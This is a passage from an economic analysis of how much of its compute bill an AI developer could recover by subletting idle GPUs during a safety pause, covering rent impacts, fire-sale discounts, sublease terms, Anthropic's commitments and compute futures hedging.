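For open-weight models, k may be high. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compared a simple model of serving costs with market prices for two versions of Llama 3 and found that providers charged less than twice the cost of renting the GPUs, which puts k above 0.5. For OpenAI and Anthropic, k is probably lower. If their gross margins are between 40 and 80 per cent, the direct cost of serving is 20 to 60 per cent of the price. These companies also seldom change their prices. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9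 per cent of weekly observations for closed models, compared with 10.5 per cent for open ones. In the short run, a fall in rents might therefore increase closed-model developers' profits more than it increases their customers' use.

How much more customers rent when prices fall depends on what they use the chips for. A startup with a fixed research budget of $10 million a month rents twice as many GPU-hours when the price halves, so its elasticity is 1. A company that only needs enough chips to serve its current customers has an elasticity near zero until it finds a use for more. SemiAnalysis described demand in spring 2026 as "relatively inelastic (for now)", but it was considering how far rents could rise before customers cut back. Customers who would pay much higher rents for the chips they need may still have little use for additional ones.

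For the first few months, a range of 0.5 to 1 seems reasonable. If a third of other users can respond and the forecasts for the end of 2026 are right, releasing half of OpenAI's fleet would lower rents on new deals by about 19 to 34 per cent, and releasing half of Anthropic's would lower them by about 14 to 25 per cent. After a year, with the whole market able to respond, OpenAI's release would lower rents by only 7 to 14 per cent. The formula can't be checked against November 2026, because the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic gave up were too small a part of the market to explain the falls that month.

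### When does releasing fewer chips earn more?

When a large seller offers more chips, it lowers the rent on all its chips. If it releases 1 per cent more, the percentage fall in rent is its share of the market, q/(Q + q), divided by the elasticity, *e*. With a 20 per cent share and an elasticity of 0.5, for example, the rent falls by 0.4 per cent and the seller still gains. Its income peaks when its share equals *e*. If *e* is 1 or more, releasing another chip always raises its income.

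In the whole market, no developer comes close to that limit. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was 5 per cent of the world's capacity, so OpenAI would have earned more by holding chips back only if *e* had been below 0.05. If just a tenth of the market had been open, the same chips would have made up 37 per cent of the capacity on offer or in use there. With an elasticity of 0.3, OpenAI would then have earned most by releasing about three-quarters of them.

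Holding back a quarter of its chips would have raised the developer's rental income by only about 3 per cent. A better reason to hold them back may be that the developer could use them for safety research or its own customers without losing rental income. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, it would lose only about 9 per cent of that income, because the last chips rented out in a thin market add little to the total.

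### Forced sales and aircraft

The formula gives the going rent after a release, but a seller in financial trouble may have to accept less. Shleifer and Vishny explained why in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992). The companies that can make the best use of a specialised asset are usually in the same industry as the seller. When the seller is struggling, they often are too, and can't afford to buy. The asset then sells for less than it would be worth to them.

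Airlines provided a good test, because an aircraft is useful mainly to other airlines and companies that lease to them. Pulvino's *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (1998) examined 467 transactions in used aircraft. During industry slumps, banks and leasing companies bought aircraft at 30 per cent below the average market price, about twice the discount that other airlines got. When the industry was growing, there was no discount. Airlines with heavy debts and little cash also received lower prices than stronger rivals. Used aircraft are easier to sell than most business assets, so discounts elsewhere could be larger.

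Franks, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Fire Sale Discounts*, found that poor maintenance by distressed airlines explained half of the discount on their aircraft. They found no evidence for the prediction of Shleifer and Vishny's theory that the aircraft would go to less productive users. If poor maintenance also explained half of Pulvino's 30 per cent discount, about 15 per cent would remain. That figure is the better comparison for a pausing developer that rents its chips from a cloud provider, because the provider maintains the servers and has to keep them working for its own sake.

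If a single developer pauses because of a danger in its own model, its rivals may still have money to spend. They may also gain some of its customers and want more chips. Renting chips takes less capital than buying an aircraft, although a startup may still be unable to afford a 25 per cent prepayment on a large cluster. A developer that paused during a boom might therefore face no forced-sale discount, judging by Pulvino's evidence.

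A developer that paused in December 2026 would have less reason for confidence. Lenders had become more cautious, some startups were already trying to get rid of capacity, and neocloud shares had fallen sharply. The pause could also hurt other companies. If the danger came from a training method that everyone used, investors might expect regulators to stop rival developers too, and those rivals might hesitate to sign new contracts.

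For safety reasons, the developer may also refuse to rent to rivals. This would probably have little effect on the market rent, because other customers could move to the developer's chips and leave their old ones for the rivals. For example, if a drug company moves its work from CoreWeave to the developer's cluster, a rival can rent the drug company's old servers. The refusal would therefore slow rivals less than it seems, though it would slow them more if the developer's chips were in large, well-connected clusters that rivals couldn't find elsewhere.

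### Several developers pausing together

If all five developers released half their capacity at once, rents would fall by 19 to 35 per cent if every other user could expand, compared with 5 to 11 per cent for OpenAI alone. This probably understates the difference, because large AI developers can put tens of thousands of connected chips to work quickly, and in a joint pause they would all be offering chips instead of renting them. The remaining customers would be smaller, slower to expand and less able to use large clusters, so both the open share of the market and the elasticity would be lower. If only a tenth of the remaining users could respond, the formula gives a fall of 70 to 91 per cent. The formula is not reliable for changes that large, but the result suggests owners might be unable to rent out some chips at any worthwhile price.

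A joint pause would also meet the condition in Shleifer and Vishny's theory, because the natural tenants would be pausing too. *Does industry-wide distress affect defaulted firms?* found that creditors of American companies that defaulted between 1982 and 1999 recovered significantly less when the whole industry was in distress. Economic downturns explained only part of this, and forced sales also contributed. A developer that pauses isn't in default, but its creditors and landlords would similarly be looking for new customers when the usual ones were missing.

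The developers would also hurt one another by competing for tenants. As a group, they would earn most by releasing chips until their combined share of the open market reached *e*. Each one acting alone would stop only when its own share reached *e*, because it would ignore how much its chips reduced the others' rents. If *e* were 0.3, two equally large competing developers could together release chips until they held up to 60 per cent of the market, twice the share that would earn them the most. They could avoid this by agreeing on how many chips to offer, but competition authorities might treat such an agreement as illegal unless a government had organised the pause.

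### What could soften the fall

Releasing the chips in stages could reduce the fall in rents. Suppose the developer has one million chips, the open market has 2.54 million, and the developer releases a quarter of its chips every three months. Suppose also that a new group of tenants is ready each time and that each sublease runs to the end of the year. Each batch would then lower rents by about 9 per cent if *e* is 1, or 17 per cent if *e* is 0.5. Releasing all the chips at once would lower rents by 28 or 49 per cent, respectively.

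But chips earn nothing while they wait to be released, and over the year 37.5 per cent of the available hours would go unsold. With *e* at 1, the developer would earn 57 per cent of the old rent by releasing the chips in stages and 72 per cent by releasing them all at once. With *e* at 0.5, the two methods would earn about the same. Staging over a year therefore pays only where customers respond very weakly to price, and tenants who know that more chips are coming may delay renting. Staging makes more sense if the developer can use the waiting chips itself, or if it spreads the release over weeks rather than quarters.

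**Delaying new chips.** JPMorgan forecasts 23.3 million chips in 2027, or about 1.9 million a month. Buyers would offset a release of one million chips if they delayed their installations by about 16 days on average. Lower rents would give them some reason to delay, but a cloud company that already has a building, a power contract and a delivery slot would lose money by waiting.

The developer could also limit the fall in rents by delaying deliveries of its new chips. Epoch AI forecasts that OpenAI will add an average of about 440,000 H100-equivalents a month during 2026, so delaying two months of deliveries would offset the release of half the fleet it had at the start of the year. This would work only if the delayed chips stayed out of data centres. If OpenAI turned down a delivery and the provider rented those chips to someone else, they would lower rents as much as a sublease would.

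**Growing demand.** A release of fixed size matters less as the market grows. If the world's capacity tripled during 2026, half of the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would be less than 2 per cent of the total by the end of 2026. A developer whose contracted deliveries kept arriving during the pause would lose much of this benefit, because the capacity it had to rent out would grow too.

Demand can also grow faster than supply and push rents up again. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing three- to fourfold. If that gap had lasted, demand would have outgrown supply by about 9 per cent a month, enough to absorb half of OpenAI's fleet in less than a month. The fall in rents in November suggests the gap had narrowed by then.

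In a severe shortage, released chips might not lower posted rents at all. In the spring of 2026, customers were waiting for capacity at prices they were willing to pay, so a developer that paused at that time could have rented many chips to them before needing to offer a discount.

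## How much of its bill could a pausing developer recover?

At late-November 2026 prices, a developer that paused for six months might recover about 83 per cent of the rent on its idle chips if its providers let it sublet most of them. If those chips were part of a sell-off as large as half of OpenAI's fleet, it might recover only 55 to 67 per cent. Anthropic's actual contracts look less favourable, and by themselves might save it only 12 to 37 per cent of the cost of its idle capacity.

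These estimates come from multiplying four factors:

Recovery rate = s × u × (q/p) × (1 − f)

Here *s* is the share of the idle capacity that the developer may sublet, and *u* is the share of the pause during which tenants pay for that capacity. The new rent is *q*, the contract rent is *p*, and *f* is the share of the new rent that goes on fees. If the pause lasts *T* months and the developer needs *d* months to find a tenant and hand over the chips, *u* is (*T* − *d*)/*T*.

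In the worked example, a developer pauses for six months, leaving idle 100,000 GPUs that it has contracted at $3 per GPU-hour. It owes about $1.31 billion for that period whatever it does with the chips.

### What sets each factor

The share of chips that the developer may sublet depends mainly on whether its providers consent. If they all refuse, the share and the recovery rate are both zero. The cases below assume a share of 50 to 90 per cent.

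The developer can partly control this share by choosing which chips to leave idle. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns work to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds. In a pause, Anthropic could move its customers' work onto Trainium chips, which few outsiders can use, and rent out the Nvidia chips.

One to two months is a reasonable assumption for how long the chips would go without a tenant. After signing with Anthropic, SpaceX waited two months for its full fee, and in November it was offering its returned H200s at least a month ahead. A developer that had to negotiate with its provider first could easily take three months.

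The ratio of new rent to contract rent varies most. For H100 contracts signed between 2023 and 2025, it ranged from 0.43 to 1.61, depending on when the developer signed and sublet. The cases use ratios of 0.5 to 2 because rents for newer chips swung more widely in 2026.

The assumed fee of 5 per cent suits a direct deal or a broker better than an open marketplace, which might keep 20 per cent. The developer should also allow for a tenant that stops paying. A 10 per cent chance of losing half the rent would cost it another 5 per cent of the rent on average.

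### Shortage, glut and the market of late 2026

The middle case uses the $5 an hour that SpaceX was asking for its returned H200s, because that is the only recent public price for a single block of tens of thousands of chips. The other middle values are halfway between those in the shortage and glut cases. All inputs except the $5 are assumptions.

| | Shortage | Middle case | Middle case in a large sell-off | Glut |
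|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that may be sublet | 90% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Time without a tenant | 1 month | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 2 months |
| New rent per GPU-hour | $6.00 | $5.00 | $3.30–4.05 | $1.50 |
| Fees | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Income over six months | $1.87 billion | $1.09 billion | $0.72–0.88 billion | $0.21 billion |
| **Recovery rate** | **143%** | **83%** | **55–67%** | **16%** |

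The 143 per cent is best treated as an upper limit, because in a shortage the provider could rent out the chips at $6 itself and so has little reason to let the developer keep the whole profit. If the provider demanded half the profit on each hour in return for its consent, the developer would recover 109 per cent. If the provider instead took the chips back after a month and stopped charging for them, the developer would recover 75 per cent.

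In a glut, the factors tend to get worse together. Tenants have more clusters to choose from, so chips sit idle for longer and rent for less. Lenders also worry more about a new tenant's credit, which could make providers slower to agree. In early December, market prices were still far from the $1.50 in the glut case.

In the middle case, the developer loses about $220 million over six months. To recover its whole bill, it would have to rent the chips out at about $6, twice what it pays, because the other three factors together halve its income.

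On its own, a block of 100,000 H200s would lower rents by only about 1 per cent, according to the formula for price impact, if a third of other users could respond. But an AI developer that paused all its research would release many more chips. Releasing half of OpenAI's fleet could lower rents by 19 to 34 per cent in the first few months, which would cut the $5 rent to between $3.30 and $4.05 for every chip released.

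That adjustment may be slightly too large. SpaceX was already asking 23 per cent less than the going rate, so the $5 probably includes part of the discount for a big block. The estimate of 19 to 34 per cent also assumes that every freed chip reaches the market, whereas in this case providers keep 30 per cent of them off it. On the other hand, the $5 is only an asking price, and the actual price may be lower.

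The contract price matters as much as the market price. A developer that had contracted its H200s at $5.27 per GPU-hour, the average rate Anthropic first paid SpaceX, would recover only 47 per cent of its bill in the middle case, before any price impact. A developer that signed long contracts for the newest chips at October's rents would recover even less, about 30 to 35 per cent, if it had to sublet at late November's long-term rents, which were reportedly 30 to 40 per cent lower for some contracts.

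### Which assumption matters most

The developer recovers nine times as much in the shortage case as in the glut case. That difference is the product of three factors: 4 from the new rent, 1.8 from the share the developer may sublet, and only 1.25 from the time without a tenant. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in the middle case, before any price impact.

| Assumption changed | Worse value | Recovery | Better value | Recovery |
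|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rent | $1.50 | 25% | $6.00 | 100% |
| Share that may be sublet | 50% | 59% | 90% | 107% |
| Time without a tenant | 3 months | 55% | 1 month | 92% |
| Fees | 20% | 70% | None | 88% |

The developer has little control over the market rent on the day it pauses, but it can often influence what share of its chips it is allowed to sublet. Getting consent for 90 per cent of its chips instead of 50 per cent would bring in about $620 million more over six months. Avoiding the 5 per cent fee would save less than $60 million, so paying a good broker or lawyer is probably worthwhile if it helps to get that consent.

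### When the pause and the sublease differ in length

A short pause may end before any tenant starts using the chips. The table varies only the length of the pause, using the assumptions of the three main cases and again leaving out the developer's own effect on rents.

| Length of pause | Rent owed | Shortage | Middle case | Glut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $219 million | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | $657 million | 114% | 55% | 8% |
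| 6 months | $1.31 billion | 143% | 83% | 16% |
| 12 months | $2.63 billion | 157% | 97% | 20% |

In a two-week pause like OpenAI's in August 2026, a developer should expect to recover nothing from subletting, though the loss is comparatively small, about $100 million on 100,000 GPUs. The table also assumes that the developer knows from the start how long it will pause. A developer that expects to resume within a month may not look for tenants, and if the danger then turns out to be harder to fix, it will start negotiating a month late.

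The opposite problem arises when the sublease outlasts the pause. Suppose the developer in the middle case signs a one-year sublease for 70,000 GPUs, starting six weeks into the pause. When it resumes research after six months, its tenant has the chips for another seven and a half months, so the developer has to wait or rent replacements.

If the developer rents replacement GPUs, the mismatch costs it the difference between the short-term rent it pays and the sublease income it receives. For each GPU, that is 730 × L × [r − q(1 − f)], where L is the number of months of overlap and r is the hourly rent for the replacement. If the replacement rent is $6.53, the H200 price on Ornn's index in late November, and the developer keeps $4.75 of the $5 its tenant pays, it loses $1.78 per GPU-hour. The loss over the whole overlap is about $680 million. Subtracting that from the $1.09 billion the developer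 earned during the pause reduces its recovery rate from 83 to 31 per cent.

The mismatch can also work in the developer's favour. If rents kept falling and it could rent replacements for $4 an hour by the time it resumed, it would make about $290 million on the overlap, and its overall recovery rate would be 105 per cent. This is realistic, because long-term rents in late November implied that prices would fall substantially in 2027. But the developer would be betting on that fall, and if a shortage returned, it might not find 70,000 connected chips at any price.

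If the developer can end the sublease on 90 days' notice, as SpaceX can with its customers, the overlap lasts at most three months. At the same prices, the developer could accept about $1.12 an hour less in rent in exchange for that right and do no worse than with the fixed one-year sublease. If it foresaw the end of the pause and gave notice 90 days ahead, it would avoid the overlap.

The developer could instead rent out its chips a month at a time. At $6.53 an hour, monthly rentals would earn more than a six-month sublease at $5 if the chips were rented for at least 77 per cent of the hours. That might be achievable for a few thousand GPUs but would be hard for 70,000, because the index reflects much smaller rentals and every change of tenant leaves the chips idle for some days.

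The gap between short-term and long-term rents can change quickly. In April, SiliconANGLE reported that some long contracts cost more than on-demand rentals. At those prices, a long sublease would have looked like the better deal, but it would also have kept the developer from using its chips during the worst of the shortage.

### Subletting or serving more customers

A developer can also use its freed chips to sell more access to its existing models. On average, this earns far more per chip than renting the chips out. According to Kahn, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, and it spent $2.4 billion serving its customers. That is about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent on serving. At that ratio, a GPU that costs $3 an hour would bring in about $20 an hour.

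That average is out of date. Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell 49 per cent, after which a chip that produced no more tokens than before would earn about $10 an hour. B200 rents rose 48 per cent over the same period, so the ratio of a B200's rent to its token revenue would have risen to about 2.9 times its earlier level. More efficient software would have made that increase smaller by letting each chip produce more tokens.

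Even at $10 an hour, the developer would need extra paying work for only about 24 per cent of its idle hours to match the income from subletting in the middle case. It could start at once, without a provider's consent or a tenant's approval, but finding the extra work would be difficult.

In a shortage, a pausing developer may already have customers who would use its freed chips. When Anthropic announced its expanded deal with Amazon in the spring, it acknowledged that rapid growth had made its service less reliable, especially at peak hours. Freed research chips would have helped. But chips used only at peak hours sit idle the rest of the day, and more reliable service for people on free plans or fixed subscriptions brings in little money directly.

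Without unmet demand, the developer would have to cut its prices to fill its idle chips, and this would recover little because existing customers would pay less too. Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate of the price elasticity for a single provider is 1.11. If it applied to Anthropic, a 10 per cent price cut would raise use by about 12 per cent but revenue by about 1 per cent, or $200 million on the third quarter's $17.0 billion. If rivals cut their prices in response, revenue would probably fall.

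A discount would work better if it went only to customers who commit to extra use. Quartz reports that OpenAI's Guaranteed Capacity programme gives business customers assured access to computing for one, two or three years, with larger discounts for longer commitments. OpenAI offers a limited allocation and says it will keep enough capacity for ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex. Altman said at the time that customers wanted certainty because capacity would be scarce "for some time".

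Selling such commitments during a pause is somewhat like signing a long sublease. The shortest term is a year, so a developer that resumed research after six months would still have to serve these customers for six more. However, it could serve them from any suitable chips, including newer and cheaper ones, whereas a subtenant has a right to a particular cluster. If better software halved the computing needed for each token, the developer would also get half of the chips back early.

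The commitments would be hardest to sell when the developer most needed the money. In a glut, customers have less reason to worry about scarce capacity. They also have less reason to commit to a developer that has stopped building new models while its rivals continue.

For most developers, the best plan is probably to use freed chips to serve waiting customers first and sublet the rest. This order also fits the likely timing, because customers can absorb chips within days, while a large sublease takes a month or more to arrange.

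### What Anthropic could recover

Anthropic has disclosed enough about its commitments for a rough estimate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of these commitments falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. An earlier filing gave a slightly lower figure, of which Cape Fear Advisors attributed about $45.8 billion to longer-term suppliers such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom. SpaceX's contracts probably account for most of the rest.

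Suppose Anthropic stopped all research except safety work from January to June 2027. If it paid the longer-term suppliers at an even rate, it would owe them about $22.9 billion for those six months. Unless it gave notice, it would also owe SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, or $18.6 billion, bringing the total to about $41.5 billion.

Research took up most of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research and $2.4 billion for serving customers, which would make research 80 per cent of a $12.1 billion total. But Zinner reports that computing and infrastructure cost 55 per cent of revenue, or only about $9.0 billion. Subtracting Kahn's figure for serving from that lower total leaves 73 per cent for research. Even the lower share is only about a point below the 74 per cent estimated for OpenAI in 2024, despite Anthropic's much higher revenue. To allow for safety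 research and further growth in customer use, we assume that 60 per cent of Anthropic's capacity would stand idle in the pause, at a cost of $24.9 billion.

Anthropic would do best to concentrate its idle capacity at SpaceX, since those are the contracts it can end. It could run its customers' work on chips from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, where it owes a minimum anyway. Ending a contract raises the recovery rate as much as finding a tenant who starts paying the full contract rent, with no fees, from the day the contract ends.

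Anthropic could leave one SpaceX agreement in early April at the earliest and the other at the end of May, saving three months' rent on the first and one month's on the second. It has not disclosed how the combined monthly rent of $3.1 billion is divided between them, so it could save anywhere from $3.1 billion to $9.3 billion, or 12 to 37 per cent of what its idle capacity would cost. If the pause began in April, Anthropic could give notice on both agreements on the first day and save the full $9.3 billion.

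Anthropic would lose those chips for good and would have to find others when it resumed research. To keep them, it would need SpaceX's permission to sublet, on terms that neither company has published. SpaceX's reduced rates for small clusters of Blackwell chips are about what Anthropic already pays, so Anthropic could not expect much profit from subletting. If SpaceX let Anthropic sublet every chip, finding tenants took six weeks and fees were 5 per cent, Anthropic would recover about 71 per cent of its SpaceX bill.

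SpaceX might also agree to waive the notice period. If it did so on the first day of the pause, Anthropic would save the whole $18.6 billion, or 75 per cent of the cost of its idle capacity. SpaceX might have agreed in the spring, when it could have found new customers quickly. But with 50,000 H200s already on offer and rents falling, it now has good reason to hold Anthropic to the contract.

The other $6.3 billion of idle capacity would be with the longer-term suppliers. Anthropic might be able to spend less with them now and more later, but that would postpone the cost without recovering any of it. The safest estimate of what it could recover from this part is therefore zero, unless Google or Amazon agreed to take capacity back.

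Anthropic could afford the pause even if it recovered nothing. Sean counts $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion in undrawn credit at the end of September, before any money from the stock-market listing. The six-month bill of $41.5 billion is less than a third of that, and customers would still be paying for existing models. The recovery rate therefore has less effect on whether the company survives than on how much it loses by pausing, and so how tempted it might be not to pause.

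### Costs that resale cannot cover

Staff and other running costs continue during a pause. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter, so its costs were about $17.5 billion. Those costs included $9.9 billion for computing and infrastructure and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. That leaves about $5.7 billion for staff and everything else, or $11.3 billion over six months. Anthropic might cut its marketing, but it would want to keep its researchers, who could otherwise join a rival that had not paused.

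A pausing developer could lose more in revenue than it spends on idle chips, because many customers can leave at short notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments, and that in June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. That is less than two months' sales at the third quarter's rate.

A pause could also stop revenue from growing. Cape Fear Advisors set out two paths for Anthropic's revenue over the four quarters after September 2026: $81.7 billion if growth slows, and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's rate. With no growth, Anthropic would take in about $67.8 billion, or about $14 billion less than on the slow path and $126 billion less than on the fast one. Growth is unlikely to stay on the fast path, but even the $14 billion is more than the most Anthropic could save by giving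 SpaceX notice.

In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, building AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A research pause would halt that work. If only Anthropic paused, its own prospectus would give investors a reason to expect lasting damage.

Investors could do less to prevent a pause at Anthropic than at most companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit of developing AI responsibly. A company organised by the founders also holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. But shareholders can sell, and a lower share price makes raising money and paying staff in stock more expensive.

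Some of Anthropic's financing also depends on growth. Zinner reports that Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but can defer part of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Another $15 billion from Amazon becomes available as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A pause that reduced revenue or delayed new capacity could make some of this money unavailable while Anthropic was paying for idle chips. Broadcom and Google, which have promised to cover some of the losses if Anthropic's data-centre debt goes unpaid, would also watch its revenue closely.

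OpenAI might find investors harder to reassure. Quartz cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told colleagues that slower revenue growth could leave the company unable to honour future computing contracts. OpenAI disputed the report. If Friar's reported concern was right, a pause that slowed sales could threaten the company even if it sublet its existing chips on good terms.

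A developer cannot sublet chips it has not received. About 92 per cent of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments falls due after September 2027. A pause would not entitle Anthropic to refuse delivery.

Deliveries during the pause also reduce the recovery rate. Suppose the developer in the middle case receives another 10,000 GPUs at the start of each month from the second to the sixth. These add about $330 million to its bill. If each batch takes six weeks to rent out, the developer recovers only 59 per cent of that amount, and the last batch earns nothing before the pause ends.

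The developer could try to transfer future deliveries to another customer, which would avoid the weeks when the chips sit idle. But it would then receive long-term rents. On $10 billion of contracts signed at October's prices, a fall of 30 to 40 per cent would leave it $3 billion to $4 billion short.

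## Can a developer protect itself before a pause?

Futures contracts on GPU rents could protect a developer against a fall in prices, but in November 2026 the main US exchanges were still waiting for permission to offer them. Futures also don't help a developer that isn't allowed to sublet its chips. It has to negotiate that right with its provider, ideally before it signs the provider's contract.

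### Futures on GPU rents

A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. Axios' *The push to create a futures market for AI compute* (2026) gives the example of a farmer who sells soybean futures to guard against falling prices. Similarly, if a developer with chips to rent out sold compute futures and rents then fell, it would earn less from its tenants but profit on the futures.

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes one contract on Silicon Data's H100 index and another on its B200 index. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a month, and settles in cash rather than in computing time. A developer that sells a contract at $3.00 an hour gains $73 if the index settles at $2.90. CME planned to list contracts for 36 consecutive months, which would let a developer fix a price up to three years ahead.

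Nodal Exchange (2026), which runs a large market in electricity futures, announced rival contracts in September with the price-data firm Compute Desk. These would also settle in cash. Compute Desk's indexes draw on private GPU deals, so they should be closer to what a large seller would get than CME's, which follow hourly rents at neoclouds. Anthropic is one of Compute Desk's backers, so if it traded these futures, it would have a stake in the firm that calculates the settlement price.

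CME had hoped to start trading on 5 October. The CFTC then extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, to examine issues it considered novel or complex, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026). In mid-November, CME Group was still advertising a launch "later this year", subject to review. Nodal was still seeking approval on 18 November, according to Srinivasan's *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (2026). Neither exchange's contracts therefore had any trading volume or open interest (the number of contracts outstanding).

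A few similar products already trade. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained in August that the CFTC was holding up CME's contracts although Kalshi, an exchange best known for bets on events, already offered something similar (Bautzer 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). Cahill also found perpetual futures, which have no end date, trading offshore. It is unclear how much trading either market could absorb.

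### A hedge on 100,000 H100s

To cover 100,000 H100s for six months, a developer would have to sell 600,000 one-month contracts, worth about $1.31 billion at $3 an hour. CME seems to have expected far smaller trades, at least at first, since it set the minimum for a block trade, a large deal that two parties arrange privately, at five contracts. For the developer to hold no more than a tenth of the open interest, the market would need six million contracts, enough to cover a million GPUs for six months.

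Suppose such a market existed and the developer sold all 600,000 contracts at $3.00. If rents then fell 30 per cent, to $2.10, and stayed there, the developer would make $394 million. CME's trading and settlement fees for a non-member would be $4 million to $5 million, not counting brokers' charges or the cost of putting up collateral.

The table shows what share of its rent the developer would recover if its contract rent were also $3.00. As in the middle case for a six-month pause, it may sublet 70 per cent of its chips, takes six weeks to find tenants and pays 5 per cent in fees. The figures leave out the small cost of the futures.

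| What happens | Rental income | Recovery with no hedge | With 600,000 contracts | With 300,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents fall 30% | $459 million | 35% | 65% | 50% |
| Rents stay the same | $655 million | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rents rise 30% | $852 million | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| Index falls 30%, developer's own rent falls 40% | $393 million | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Rents fall 30%, provider bans subletting | None | 0% | 30% | 15% |
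| Rents rise 30%, provider bans subletting | None | 0% | −30% | −15% |

The developer expects to earn rent on about half of its GPU-hours, so it should sell only about 300,000 futures contracts. It would then recover 50 per cent whichever way rents moved, and lose the rest to empty months, fees and chips it is not allowed to sublet. If the provider banned all subletting, the developer would have no rental income to protect, and the futures would be a bet on falling rents.

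A developer that sells futures also can't lock in more than buyers will pay that day. If buyers already expected H100s to rent for $2.50 in the spring, a developer contracted to pay $3 could not use futures to avoid the 50-cent loss.

A hedge can also fall short if its index does not track the capacity the customer uses, as Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* warns. CME has not proposed a B300 contract, so an owner of B300s would have to sell B200 futures to hedge. In the autumn of 2026, Ornn's B300 index fell 24 per cent, but its B200 index peaked weeks later and lost only 9 per cent. That hedge would have covered less than half of the fall, and might have lost money for the first few weeks.

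A developer would not want to keep such a hedge all the time. In a normal year it rents more and more chips, so rising rents already hurt it, and the futures would lose money at the same time. Ornn's H100 index rose by 59 cents between early August and early September 2026. On 300,000 contracts, that rise would have cost the developer about $129 million in cash within five weeks. It makes more sense to sell futures only once a pause looks likely, when the developer knows something the buyers do not.

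### Trading before the announcement

In US futures markets, unlike the stock market, companies can generally trade on private knowledge of their own plans. A grain company that has decided to sell its inventory can hedge before it tells anyone. The CFTC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, bans deception and the use of information that a trader obtained by fraud or in breach of a duty. When it adopted the rule in 2011, the CFTC said it did not mean to stop companies from trading on lawfully obtained private information. A developer could therefore probably sell futures before announcing its own pause, though the CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) does not address that case.

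A developer protecting itself before a pause could not tell buyers that training was going ahead as usual. If it was discussing a joint pause with rivals, it might not be able to trade on what they told it in confidence. Employees who sold futures for themselves would be misusing their employer's information.

Manipulation is a bigger legal risk, because the developer's own sell-off could lower rents by a fifth or more. Renting out chips it no longer needs is ordinary business. But selling far more futures than it had spare chips, or flooding the venues an index samples with chips just before settlement, would look like an attempt to force the price down. Announcing a pause it did not intend to carry out, in order to profit from its futures, would be fraud.

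Even a lawful sale could reveal the pause. Traders would notice someone selling 300,000 contracts and might guess who it was. If buyers came to expect AI developers to sell just before bad news, they would offer all developers lower prices.

### Agreeing the sale in advance

A forward contract for physical capacity addresses some problems that futures don't. The developer and a tenant agree now on a rent and a start date, so the developer has a tenant as well as a price. Cahill reports that some platforms already match parties for such deals. But a developer that has promised chips from April must hand them over in April, even if the danger turns out to be a false alarm.

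Other companies want to make reserved capacity easier to transfer. Hyperbolic, which links the chips of about 30 neoclouds, raised $30 million in October, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Hyperbolic's $30M Bet That GPU Capacity Becomes a Traded Market* (2026). Its chief executive, Jasper Zhang, proposes a market where customers could resell reservations they no longer need. According to Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age*, Compute Desk and the exchange company Architect plan a network that would let traders convert futures into GPU capacity. A developer could use either service only for chips its provider let it transfer.

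The cheapest protection is probably to get permission to sublet when signing the original contract. The provider wants the business then, whereas during a pause it knows the developer is losing money every day. The contract could define acceptable tenants by their credit and ownership, and treat a tenant as approved if the provider doesn't object within ten working days. The developer would stay liable for the rent, so the provider would risk little. The developer might pay for the permission with a share of any profit from subletting, which would cost it nothing when rents fall. In the middle case for 100,000 GPUs, being able to sublet 90 per cent of them instead of 50 per cent was worth about $620 million over six months.

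### Paying for a way out

A developer can avoid long commitments by renting for shorter periods, but this is very expensive in a shortage. At the rates Cape Fear Advisors found in 2026, renting a 100-megawatt site on three- to six-month commitments would cost $2.1 billion to $3.0 billion more per year than renting it on five-year contracts. A developer might accept that for a small part of its fleet, but renting everything this way would cost far more than most pauses.

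A provider can't easily borrow against a long contract if the customer can end it on 90 days' notice, as Anthropic can in its deals with SpaceX. SpaceX could accept this term because it had already built its data centres. A neocloud that needs a loan to buy the chips would probably demand a higher rent or refuse.

A narrower clause could cost much less. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 GPUs for three years at $3 an hour, and may suspend its payments once, for up to six months, if it pauses for safety reasons. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it suspends payments for the full six months, and the provider can recover half the lost rent from other customers, the provider's expected loss is about $66 million, or 2.5 cents per GPU-hour over the whole contract. If the chance is 20 per cent and the provider recovers only a fifth, the cost rises to 8 cents, still less than 3 per cent of the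 rent.

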